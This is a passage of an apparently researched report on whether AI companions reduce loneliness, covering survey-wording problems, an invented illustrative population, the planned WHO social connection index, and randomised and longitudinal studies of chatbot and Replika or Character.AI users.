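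The loneliness question doesn't mention other people, so a companion that makes a person feel less lonely improves the answer whether or not the person counts it as a relationship. For the question about satisfaction with "personal relationships", a man who takes this to mean human relationships has none to rate, but he might still choose 9 out of 10 because he is happy without them. The companion would then have improved his answer only by changing what he wants from other people.

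VanderWeele's index has the same problem. Two of its ten main questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 10, are about relationships. One covers how content people are with their friendships and relationships, and the other covers whether those relationships are as satisfying as they would want. If an AI companion raised both answers from 3 to 9, the person's total would rise by 12 points out of 100. Neither question covers who the relationships are with or whether they include practical help. The other eight questions cover happiness, health, purpose and character, so they might reflect some of the harm if life with an AI were going badly in other ways, but they couldn't show that a person had no human ties.

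Questions about particular kinds of support reveal more than a single yes-or-no question. The EU Loneliness Survey of 2022 asked about four kinds. The OECD reports that, on average across 22 European countries, 62% of respondents always had someone who loved them and made them feel wanted, 60% had someone to help if they were ill in bed, 58% had someone to do enjoyable things with, and 57% had someone to confide in about private fears. On the wide reading, an AI companion could plausibly provide all of these except help for someone ill in bed. A country where many people were bonded to AI might therefore have unusually high figures for confiding and low ones for help during illness.

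### Why good feelings can go with little contact

People who see their friends every day are hardly less likely to be lonely than other people. The OECD used the European survey's answers from 23 countries in 2022 to calculate how closely the different aspects of social connection go together:

| | Lonely most or all of the time | Dissatisfied with relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Meets family in person daily | −0.01 | −0.02 |
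| Meets friends in person daily | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Contacts family remotely daily | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Contacts friends remotely daily | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Lonely most or all of the time | – | 0.24 |

Since each of these is a yes-or-no measure, the correlations are easier to judge as percentages. If p is the share of people who meet friends daily, q the share who are often lonely and r the correlation between the two, then:

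share who are both = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

About 11% of Europeans meet friends daily and about 6% are lonely most or all of the time. With r = −0.02, the steps are:

1. 0.11 × 0.06 = 0.0066, the share who would be both if the two were unrelated.
2. −0.02 × √(0.11 × 0.89 × 0.06 × 0.94) = −0.0015.
3. 0.0066 − 0.0015 = 0.0051, the share who are both.
4. 0.0051 ÷ 0.11 = 4.6%.

Roughly 4.6% of people who meet friends daily are often lonely, compared with 6.2% of everyone else. The same calculation gives a far bigger difference for the 4% of people who are dissatisfied with their relationships. About 34% of them are often lonely, compared with 5% of the rest.

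The correlations understate the link between contact and loneliness, because frequent loneliness and daily meetings are both uncommon. Even if nobody who met friends daily were ever lonely, the correlation would reach only about −0.09. The measure also puts someone who sees friends five evenings a week in the same category as someone who never sees anyone, so the figures don't show that people can do without human contact and feel fine. The data also come from a time before most people had used a modern chatbot.

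Because the correlations are weak, one kind of indicator is a poor guide to the other. If nearly everyone with little contact were lonely, a low national loneliness rate would be good evidence that people were seeing each other. With differences as small as 4.6% and 6.2%, it is very weak evidence. A country's loneliness rate could stay low while contact collapsed, and the combination would not be statistically unusual. The OECD also finds no clear relationship across countries, as some with little daily socialising also have little dissatisfaction.

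AI companions could weaken the link further. Chen and colleagues surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, 168 of whom used AI for companionship. They measured loneliness on the three-item scale, with totals from 3 to 9, and adjusted for health, income, living arrangements and other circumstances. Companionship users scored 1.6 points lower on loneliness than non-users where human networks were fairly weak (at the lower quartile), and 0.7 points lower where they were fairly strong (at the upper quartile).

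One would expect this pattern if AI companions made up for some of what a small network lacks. But a survey at a single point in time can't establish that they did, since lonely people who got nothing from an AI may have stopped using it. Among users, those who depended more on the AI to manage their emotions were lonelier, by about 0.75 points for each additional point on a five-point dependence scale.

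### A population of 1,000

Suppose a country has 1,000 people, and 700 of them have an AI as their closest tie. Of those 700, 200 also have a human to turn to and 500 don't. The population figures below are invented and assume that the AI companions keep most people content. The last column gives real OECD averages, which cover slightly different groups of countries.

| Indicator | Human closest (300) | AI closest, human to turn to (200) | AI closest, no human to turn to (500) | Whole population | OECD average |
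|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone to count on, wide reading | 300 | 200 | 500 | 100% | 90% |
| Someone to count on, narrow reading | 300 | 200 | 0 | 50% | 90% |
| Often lonely | 18 | 10 | 20 | 4.8% | 6% |
| Dissatisfied with relationships | 12 | 6 | 12 | 3% | 4% |
| Meets friends in person daily | 36 | 14 | 10 | 6% | 11% |
| Contacts friends remotely daily, wide reading | 87 | 200 | 500 | 78.7% | 29% |
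| Contacts friends remotely daily, narrow reading | 87 | 43 | 20 | 15% | 29% |

A government could present very different pictures of social connection while accurately reporting people's answers. If it published loneliness, dissatisfaction and the support figure under the wide reading, it could say its people were better connected than the OECD average on all three. If it instead published in-person meetings and the support figure under the narrow reading, it would report a crisis, with half its people having nobody to count on, compared with at most 20% in any OECD country.

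A real survey would probably produce a support figure between 50% and 100%, because some of the 500 would count the AI and others wouldn't. If 80% of the 500 did, 900 of the 1,000 people would say they had someone to count on. That is 90%, the same as the OECD average, so nobody would have reason to suspect from the figure that half the population had no human to turn to.

The contact figures would look worse, but not necessarily alarming. The share of people in this population who meet friends daily is about half the OECD average, but in-person contact in OECD countries has been falling since 2006, so a further fall might seem to continue that trend. On the wide reading, remote contact would rise so much that statisticians might conclude that friends had moved their conversations online.

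Relying on in-person contact alone would be no better. The US Census Bureau has used getting together with friends or family fewer than three times a week as one sign of possible isolation, and the OECD reports that nearly 80% of Americans fell below that threshold in 2024. Most of them are presumably not isolated in a way that should worry a government. In the invented country, low in-person contact would be a useful warning only alongside a narrow-reading figure for support, which shows whether people who seldom meet others still have someone to call.

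In the invented population, many people with strong AI ties have little human support, and there is some evidence of this pattern in China. Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use*, asked 1,090 people there about the support they got from AI and, separately, in real life, and sorted them into five groups by the kinds of AI support they reported. The 378 people in the group that drew the most emotional support and companionship from AI averaged 1.76 for support received in real life, the lowest of any group. The 154 people in the group that got the least support of any kind from AI averaged 3.58, the highest.

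If this pattern is real, the wide reading would most improve the answers of people with the least human support, the group for which a government would most want an accurate figure. But Wang-Sun and colleagues present the results as exploratory and did not test the relationship between AI use and real-life support statistically. The group with the most AI companionship also scored lowest on needing support, at 1.55, which is odd if they turn to AI because they lack support. The five groups rank in the same order on well-being and all three measures of real-life support, so some of the difference may come from how people used the answer scale.

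### The planned WHO index

The World Health Organization (WHO) wants to produce a single measure of how connected people are in as many countries as possible. A commission that WHO set up for three years in November 2023 recommended it. The plain-language summary of the commission's report, WHO's *From loneliness to social connection* (2025), calls for a global "social connection index" and a ten-year effort to collect the data regularly from all countries. A 20-member advisory group is helping to develop the index. According to WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on Social Connection (TAG-SC)*, the group's job includes advising on what the index should measure, which questions to use and which existing data could serve. WHO does not appear to have published the index or its questions yet, so it is not clear how the index will treat AI companions.

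The commission's summary defines social connection in terms of people, including "people we chat with online". It mentions robot companions and chatbots only as possible ways to help lonely people, along with befriending schemes and therapy. A health service could therefore give an isolated man a chatbot, find that his loneliness score had improved and record a success, even though he was as isolated as before by WHO's definition.

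The overview to the OECD's chapter on digital technology focuses on social media and the effects of moving socialising online. It cites preliminary evidence that socialising online does much less for well-being than meeting in person, but this evidence compares two ways of interacting with other people. WHO's summary and the OECD's list of definitions both refer only to people, and neither specifies whether a chatbot could count as one of a person's ties.

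The choice of questions for the index could matter as much as any formal definition. WHO's summary gives two examples of support: having someone to talk to when sad, and having someone to call if the car breaks down. If the index asked about the first, all 1,000 people in the invented country could say yes on the wide reading. Fewer would probably say yes to the second, although some of the 500 might count their AI there too if it could book a tow truck.

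## What randomised trials found when people were given chatbots

People who choose an AI companion may already be lonelier than people who don't, so comparing the two groups can't show what effect the companion had. A randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or do something else. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them is probably due to what they were assigned.

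The trial results seem to conflict. People feel less lonely just after talking with a chatbot, yet weeks of daily chats barely change their scores on longer loneliness questionnaires. In another trial, people who stopped using AI became slightly less lonely.

### Loneliness just before and just after a chat

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) measured loneliness immediately before and after 15 minutes of a randomly assigned activity. It used the three-item scale, but participants rated how they felt at that moment on a 100-point range. The changes below are in standard deviations.

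| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking with a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −0.25 |
| Talking with a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −0.30 |
| Talking with a human stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −0.24 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −0.11, not significant |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +0.15 |

Loneliness fell by 6.8 points with the chatbot and 7.1 with the stranger. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the two work equally well, but the groups were too small to establish that. The reported test statistics imply a margin of error of about 3.5 points for the chatbot and 5.8 for the stranger. Combined, these give √(3.5² + 5.8²) ≈ 7, so either could really have been about 7 points better than the other. The researchers also excluded 305 of their 601 recruits for failing comprehension checks. Most of the 305 had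 failed one confusing question, and the results held when the researchers included these people.

In a week-long experiment, one group talked with a chatbot for 15 minutes a day and another only rated their loneliness once a day. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations. The main analysis covered people who completed all seven days, 314 in the chatbot group and 362 in the control group. Chatbot users' loneliness ratings averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it, a fall of 0.20 standard deviations. Their ratings after a session were also lower than the control group's, and the difference was statistically significant on four of the seven days.

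Chatbot users seem to have had a short spell of relief on each of the seven days, with little sign that it lasted until the next. If it had, they should have come back less lonely than the control group. They averaged 36.6 on loneliness before their sessions, which is no better overall than the control group's 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on days 2, 3 and 5. Loneliness fell gradually in both groups during the week, and at least as fast in the control group. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that a daily check-in may itself have felt caring.

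The researchers later narrowed their claim. In the 2024 working paper, they wrote that AI companions can reduce loneliness, at least over a day and a week. In the journal version, which the Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes, they referred to "momentary feelings of loneliness".

The momentary effect seems solid, and it depends on how the chatbot behaves. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people the same underlying model with one of three sets of instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points among people who talked with a friendly companion and by 2.1 among those who talked with a formal assistant. It didn't change significantly among those whose chatbot would only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Participants' average ratings of how far the chatbot made them feel heard were 71, 25 and 12 out of 100 respectively.

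People who rate their loneliness twice in 20 minutes may guess that they are supposed to feel better the second time, so in a final experiment with 713 people, the researchers asked only afterwards. Loneliness averaged 25.6 in the companion group and 36.9 in the group with the limited chatbot, which would not chat, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. The 36.9 is close to what participants in the previous experiment reported before they had talked with anything, which suggests that a quarter of an hour with the limited chatbot did not make people lonelier.

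Mood followed a similar pattern in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, the source of the British survey on AI companionship. The paper mainly reports a four-week trial with the same 2,028 adults. The researchers made a chatbot warmer or colder by adding or subtracting a steering vector, a pattern of numbers, in the model's internal activity. The warm versions joked, expressed emotion and showed interest in a relationship, while the cold ones avoided this. Participants talked with their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. After a conversation, people with a warm version rated their mood 2.5 points out of 100 higher than people with a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the month.

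### Loneliness after weeks of daily use

The most direct test of whether the relief lasts is a University of British Columbia (UBC) trial with 296 students in their first semester, described in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025). For two weeks, students texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year student, or kept a journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the journal group wrote one sentence a day, and students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the trial and on day 15.

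404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer, and by about 2% both among those who texted Sam, a chatbot, and among those who wrote a sentence a day in a journal. For someone who started at 40 on the Revised UCLA scale, that would be a drop of 3.6 points with a peer and 0.8 with Sam or a journal, so the benefit of a human partner was modest.

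Sam's replies expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, so they don't seem to be the problem. Students expressed less empathy to Sam than to each other, and Li suspects that being able to care for someone helps relieve loneliness. The trial can't confirm this, because a fellow student differs from a chatbot in many other ways. Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the human pairs met briefly in person before they began texting, and that a peer can invite someone to a study group.

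The wording of the scale could also favour the human partner, because texting Sam would improve an answer about having people to talk to only if respondents count a chatbot as one of those people. But UBC describes the questions as being about "feeling left out or lacking companionship". Answers to those questions would depend little on whether a chatbot counts as a person, so the wording may explain only a small part of the difference.

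A trial of a commercial AI companion had a similar result. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 American adults to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly on a 20-item UCLA loneliness scale at any point. All 20 statements are negative, as in the 1978 original, and several describe having nobody, such as "I have nobody to talk to".

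This trial was small enough to miss a real benefit. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, chance makes the difference between the two averages vary by about √(1/78 + 1/77) = 0.16 standard deviations. A difference normally has to be about twice that, or 0.32, to count as significant. If Replika had lowered loneliness by 0.25 standard deviations, the reduction De Freitas and colleagues found just after a chat, the trial would have had about a one in three chance of detecting it.

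The month-long British trial was large enough to detect much smaller effects. Its researchers combined the eight-item UCLA scale and the six-item Lubben scale into one measure of social health. People with warm versions scored 0.04 standard deviations higher than people with cold versions (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). The interval includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance. An advantage of more than about 0.1 standard deviations is unlikely.

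However, everyone in that comparison talked with an AI. If warm and cold chatbots had relieved loneliness equally, the difference would still have been close to zero. The researchers recruited another 1,506 people who had only one conversation, but didn't randomly assign people between the two studies. The trial is therefore good evidence that a chatbot's warmth makes little difference to social health over a month, but weak evidence about whether chatting with one does.

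### Assigned conversations and chosen minutes

In a four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues, all 981 participants talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, each combining a form of chat (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a topic (personal, non-personal or open). Scores ran from 1 to 4 on the eight-item UCLA Loneliness Scale and from 0 to 5 on the Lubben Social Network Scale.

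Adjusted for time spent chatting, final loneliness scores were 0.04 points lower with the neutral voice than with text, and 0.03 points lower with the engaging voice than with text. They were 0.03 points higher for personal topics than for open conversation. These differences are statistically significant but tiny. The average score would fall by about 0.04 if one person in three improved one of their eight answers by one step, since (1 ÷ 8) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.04.

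Even these are not purely randomised effects, because they are adjusted for how long people talked, which the assignment itself changed. People with the engaging voice chatted for 6.2 minutes a day on average, and people with text for 4.4. Adjusting for a consequence of the assignment can make the groups less comparable. For example, heavy users of text may have been unusually keen to talk, while the voice made even less keen participants stay longer.

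Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample during the month. Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain this, since the study had no group without a chatbot for comparison. News reports have tended to feature another result, that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and socialised less, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. But participants chose how much extra time to spend, so this correlation can't show whether the chatting caused the loneliness. Someone who fell out with a friend in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked with ChatGPT more as a result.

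The result for personal topics has better support, because participants were randomly assigned to discuss them and the British trial found a difference in the same direction. Its researchers assigned people to discuss either emotional or political matters. After a month, those who had discussed emotional matters scored 0.06 standard deviations lower on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being. Both differences are very small, but neither suggests that a month of confiding in a chatbot makes people feel better than a month of discussing something else.

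### Contact with other people

The trials provide less evidence about human ties than about loneliness. Fang and colleagues found no clear difference in socialising between people who used a text chatbot and people who used one with either of two voices. The British trial combined loneliness and human ties in one score, so if warm chatbots had made people less lonely but also reduced their contact with friends, the two changes could have cancelled out.

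Guingrich and Graziano measured social health with an 18-item scale, which covers satisfaction with friends and relatives and whether they would help in a crisis, and found no significant difference between people who used Replika and people who played word games. They also asked whether people wanted company, support or someone to talk to at that moment. The Replika group wanted these more after a week, averaging 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.46 for the word-game group. The gap was about the same after two weeks and had gone by the third. One would expect people to want less company if Replika had met their need for it, so perhaps the chats reminded them of what they were missing.

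Participants' own accounts were more favourable than their scores on the social health scale. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends, with a correlation of about .7 by the end. But seeing Replika as humanlike was not significantly related to their scores. They may have noticed benefits that the scale missed, or people who liked Replika may have credited it with benefits it hadn't produced.

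Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, in which 89 people used a chatbot for social and emotional conversation and 60 carried on as usual. The chatbot users became more attached to the chatbot and also came to enjoy other people's company more. They may not have spent more time with others, but the result gives no sign that they turned away from them during the five weeks.

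### Giving up AI for two weeks

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran a trial that took AI assistants away instead of providing them. They recruited 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them to stop using AI assistants. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to stop for two weeks and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

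Loneliness on a UCLA scale fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. That would be about one point on the 20-to-80 scale if scores varied as much as they did among Russell and colleagues' students. People in this group also reported more frequent in-person interactions (0.18 standard deviations) and more support on a Lubben scale (0.10). Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered again.

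This trial covered AI use in general. Work and other practical tasks were the most frequent use for 84% of participants, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The likely explanation is that people who can't ask ChatGPT for a recipe or an idea sometimes ask a relative or colleague, and get some company as well as an answer. About 8% of the two-week group described doing this and 19% described seeking out more interaction, though 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

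The estimate is also fragile. Zhao and colleagues planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the one they found. Participants knew whether they were giving up AI for one day or two weeks, which may have led some to make a point of seeing friends or to expect to feel better. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%). The increase in contact and the result two weeks later make a chance finding less likely, but any one person would hardly notice a change of this size.

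### How far the type of measure explains the disagreement

| Type of measure | Trial | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary rating | De Freitas and colleagues | Before and after 15 minutes with a chatbot | Loneliness 0.20 to 0.30 SD lower |
| Momentary rating | *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* | Warm or cold chatbot | Mood 2.5 points out of 100 higher with warm |
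| Loneliness scale | UBC | Two weeks of chatbot, peer or journal | Chatbot no better than journal; lower with peer |
| Loneliness scale | Guingrich and Graziano | Three weeks of Replika or word games | No significant difference |
| Loneliness scale | Fang and colleagues | Four weeks of voice or text | 0.03 to 0.04 lower with voice, on a scale from 1 to 4 |
| Loneliness scale | Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | 0.10 SD lower after two weeks |
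| Loneliness and human ties combined | *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* | Four weeks of warm or cold chatbot | 0.04 SD better with warm, not distinguishable from zero |
| Human ties and contact | Fang and colleagues | Four weeks of voice or text | No clear difference |
| Human ties and contact | Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | Ties 0.10 SD and in-person contact 0.18 SD higher after two weeks |

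The momentary ratings differ from the loneliness scales mainly in time frame. Wording matters less, because De Freitas and colleagues used items from the same family of scales. They asked people how they felt right then, whereas under the usual UCLA instructions people report how often they feel a certain way.

Suppose a chat lowers loneliness by 5.9 points out of 100, the average in the week-long experiment, and the relief lasts an hour. Averaged over 16 waking hours, that is 5.9 ÷ 16 = 0.37 points. With a standard deviation of roughly 30 points, this is an effect of about 0.01 standard deviations, far too small for any of these trials to detect. If the relief lasted eight hours, the effect would be about 0.1 standard deviations, probably still too small for Guingrich and Graziano to detect. A chatbot could therefore make someone feel better every evening without changing her answers to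 a questionnaire about her life in general.

The questionnaires still respond quickly enough to be useful. In the UBC trial, two weeks of texting with a peer lowered students' scores. The time frame alone doesn't explain why a human stranger did no better than a chatbot in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment but clearly better in the UBC trial. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, the stranger was another paid online worker whom the participant would never meet, and a single 15-minute conversation gave them little chance to become friends. The UBC partner was at the same university and came back every day. Fisher, in *The human advantage we're not leveraging*, reports that 33% of the students stayed in touch with their human partner afterwards, compared with 14% who kept talking with Sam.

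The results also depend on the comparison group. Sitting alone for 15 minutes made people lonelier, so a chatbot looks better compared with sitting alone than with playing a pleasant word game.

The trials in which people started using chatbots and those in which people stopped conflict less than they appear to, because they studied different kinds of use. Zhao and colleagues studied people who had built AI into their working lives and then lost it, while Guingrich and Graziano gave people a companion for a few minutes a day. If Replika had raised loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations, a trial of 155 people would most likely not have detected it. The British trial could have detected an effect of that size, but only if the effect depended on the chatbot's warmth. The results in the table could all be true if chatbots cheer people up briefly and their lasting effect on loneliness is close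 to zero on average, perhaps slightly harmful.

### Why assigned chats say little about long attachments

None of the trials studied people whose closest tie was to an AI. In most, people who hadn't asked for a companion used a chatbot for a few minutes a day. Participants in Fang and colleagues' experiment averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month. The minimum of 10 minutes a day with Replika adds up to three and a half hours over three weeks. The woman who talks with her companion every evening would pass both totals in four days if she talked for an hour each time.

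Four weeks after the Replika trial, 22% of those who answered a follow-up had kept using the chatbot, compared with 62% who had kept playing the word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that this complicates the idea that AI companions are inherently addictive. The low rate of continued use also suggests that few of these participants had formed a bond they wanted to keep.

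Randomisation makes a trial trustworthy, but it also adds to the problem because the trial estimates the average effect on everyone assigned to a chatbot, including the many who would never have chosen one. Suppose 5% of people would bond closely with an AI companion, and the companion would lower their loneliness by half a standard deviation but have no effect on anyone else. The average effect would be 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 standard deviations, which even the British trial couldn't distinguish from zero. A harm of the same size to the same 5% would be just as hard to detect.

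Some attachment forms within a month. In the British trial, people were sadder each week when their conversations ended, and more so with warm chatbots. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye, and people who had talked with the AI for a month were about twice as likely to do so as those who had talked with it once. But over that month, they came to feel less understood by the AI and less connected to it. This decline may not have happened, or may have reversed, in people who still have a companion after three years.

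Most participants were also not among the people who might most need an AI companion. Petrova reports that the average UBC student rarely felt very isolated, and the psychologist Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, says that AI companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some of the elderly. The trials with older people can't yet show whether she is right. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools three trials of chatbots and robots, with 190 people. Loneliness fell by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.57, which would be an enormous benefit, to a rise of 1.23, which would be a serious harm.

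Zhao and colleagues' method comes closest to testing long attachments, because it starts with established users. Giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, which suggests that a few weeks with a new chatbot may not reveal the effects of years of use. But everyone in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who regards an AI companion as their closest friend would probably refuse, so those who accepted would tend to be less attached.

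Even if she agreed, the result would be hard to interpret. She might be miserable for the two weeks because she had lost her confidant, just as she would be if her brother stopped answering the phone. Her misery would show that she was attached to the companion, but not whether she would have been lonelier, or had more human friends, if she had never used it.

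## What surveys over time found among people who already use AI companions

In the trials, researchers mostly gave a chatbot to people who hadn't asked for one. Longitudinal surveys, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions months apart, can include people who chose an AI companion and kept it. But these surveys lack random assignment, so if a user becomes lonelier, researchers may be able to see that the chatting came first but can't be sure that it was the cause.

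Most studies of existing users link using AI for companionship to slightly more loneliness or lower well-being. But the one study that reports separately on the most strongly bonded users found that they were the least lonely.

### Two measures of loneliness in one survey

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. They surveyed people every four months, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Only 979 people answered all four surveys. Between 26% and 30% reported social use of chatbots in any one survey, but this included asking for advice on life decisions, so many of these people probably had no AI companion.

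Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways, with different results:

| | One question about emotional isolation | Broader measure of social connection |
|---|---|---|
| Did feeling worse predict more social chatbot use later? | Yes | Yes |
| Did more social chatbot use predict feeling worse later? | Yes | No significant effect |

Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that emotional isolation changes easily, while a sense of social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves. That is plausible, but Hedrih reports that the broader measure tended to fall in the months after a breakup. So any effect of chatbot use on it was probably smaller than the effect of a breakup.

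The wording of the questions may matter too. Hedrih describes the single question as asking how emotionally isolated people felt "from other people". A woman who now spends her evenings with an AI companion could truthfully say she feels more isolated from other people but still feel as connected as before, because she counts the companion. Folk and Dunn's results fit this explanation as well as they fit Dunn's.

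The difference between the two measures could also be partly chance. A significant result alongside a non-significant one does not establish that the two effects differ. Even if chatbot use had no effect on either measure, two tests at the usual 5% level would have up to a 10% chance of producing at least one false positive. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Still, a government surveying these same people would have had reason to worry about chatbots if it had tracked only the single question, but not if it had tracked only the broader measure.

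A shorter study of students, *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, also had mixed results. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second of three surveys were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social situations later, and this anxiety predicted loneliness. The researchers could not get a stricter model to work that would have separated changes within each student from lasting differences between students, so anxious students may have valued chatbots more all along.

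### A year among Character.AI users

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, who were more clearly companion users. About a year later, 439 of them answered again. The researchers measured engagement by how far chatting had become part of daily life, whether people used the chatbots for companionship, and how freely people confided in them. In the second survey only, they also asked how much time people spent with others in person.

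More engaged users spent less time with other people. The standardised coefficients were −0.17 for intensity of use, −0.14 for companionship and −0.15 for confiding. A coefficient of −0.17 means that someone one standard deviation higher on intensity spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. Those who spent less time with people also had lower well-being, with a coefficient of about 0.14. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, the part of the link between engagement and well-being that runs through in-person contact:

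−0.17 × 0.14 = −0.024

This effect is very small, about 0.03 points on a well-being scale from 1 to 7. That estimate uses a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is implied by the published figures. The average would change by the same amount if one in five users lowered one of their six answers by a single step.

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" the link between engagement and well-being, but their coefficients suggest a smaller role. For intensity of use, the part of the link that ran through in-person contact was 0.024 in size, and the part that remained after accounting for contact was −0.06. In-person contact therefore explains about 29% of the total (0.024 ÷ (0.06 + 0.024)). The remaining link was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that it is zero.

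It is also unclear what caused what. Engagement at the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later. The link depends on the engagement, contact and well-being that people reported in the second survey, although the analysis adjusts for earlier well-being. Someone who moved to a new city during the year might have seen fewer people, felt worse and talked to chatbots more, without the chatbots causing any of it.

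Zhang and colleagues tested how much timing mattered by replacing engagement at the second survey with a blend of engagement at both surveys. The link with well-being stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey. We would expect this if recent use does the harm, but also if people who had a bad year turned to chatbots towards the end of it.

### Who answered again, and what the score contains

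Almost 63% of the original participants did not return. Most had left Prolific, the website through which Zhang and colleagues recruited them, so the researchers couldn't contact them. People who had used Character.AI most intensely were less likely to return, and so were people with higher well-being. The study therefore lost many of the users most relevant to questions about people bonded to AI, perhaps including some who were doing well.

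The uneven losses also make simple comparisons of the two surveys misleading. Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the second group contained fewer of the people who had started out happy. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their main models for each person's estimated chance of returning, but this can't fully make up for differences they didn't measure.

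A separate problem is that the well-being score averages answers to six statements, three of which are about social life: "I feel lonely", "I feel a sense of belonging in my community" and "There are people who give me support and encouragement". If someone sees less of other people and so feels less belonging and support, her score falls even if she is as satisfied and cheerful as before. If her answers to the three social statements each get worse by one point and the rest stay the same, her score drops by 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 points.

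The link between contact and well-being is thus partly a link between contact and feeling socially connected. An error in the opposite direction is also possible, because respondents who counted AI companions as "people" in the last statement could hide some of the loss of human support. Separate results for each statement would have been more informative than the average.

The follow-up shows how people can gradually come to use chatbots for companionship. Users who chatted intensely at the start used the chatbots more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers accounted for how much they had already been doing so. People who named companionship as their main purpose at the start were no more likely than others to keep using the chatbots. Of the 439 people who answered again, 108 had stopped using them.

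### Users with few human ties

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had earlier surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users once for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026. Both studies recruited Character.AI users through Prolific and may share participants, so they are not fully independent evidence.

Users with smaller networks of friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. Well-being was 0.48 standard deviations lower among people who named companionship, and the difference was larger among those who used the chatbots intensely or confided in them a lot. But network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation in who named companionship.

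If AI companions made up for missing friends, having a small social network should matter less to people who use them for companionship. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of this, but Chen and colleagues found this pattern among older people in Guangzhou. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which AI companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people.

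The studies' results may differ because they compared different people. The Character.AI survey included only chatbot users, so it compared those who used chatbots for companionship with those who chatted mainly for fun or out of curiosity. Chen and colleagues compared companionship users with people who did not use AI for company. A lonely pensioner with a chatbot could be better off than a lonely pensioner without one, and still be worse off than a sociable 25-year-old who writes stories with fictional characters.

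The amount of use alone is a poor guide to how users fare. In the earlier Character.AI survey, more intense use went with higher well-being overall, but in the follow-up it went with slightly lower well-being. This may be partly because the intensity scale measures pride in using chatbots as well as time spent. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intense users who felt proud of their use or found it meaningful scored well. Among the 404 regular companion users whom Liu and colleagues surveyed, usage did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism, network size and problematic use did.

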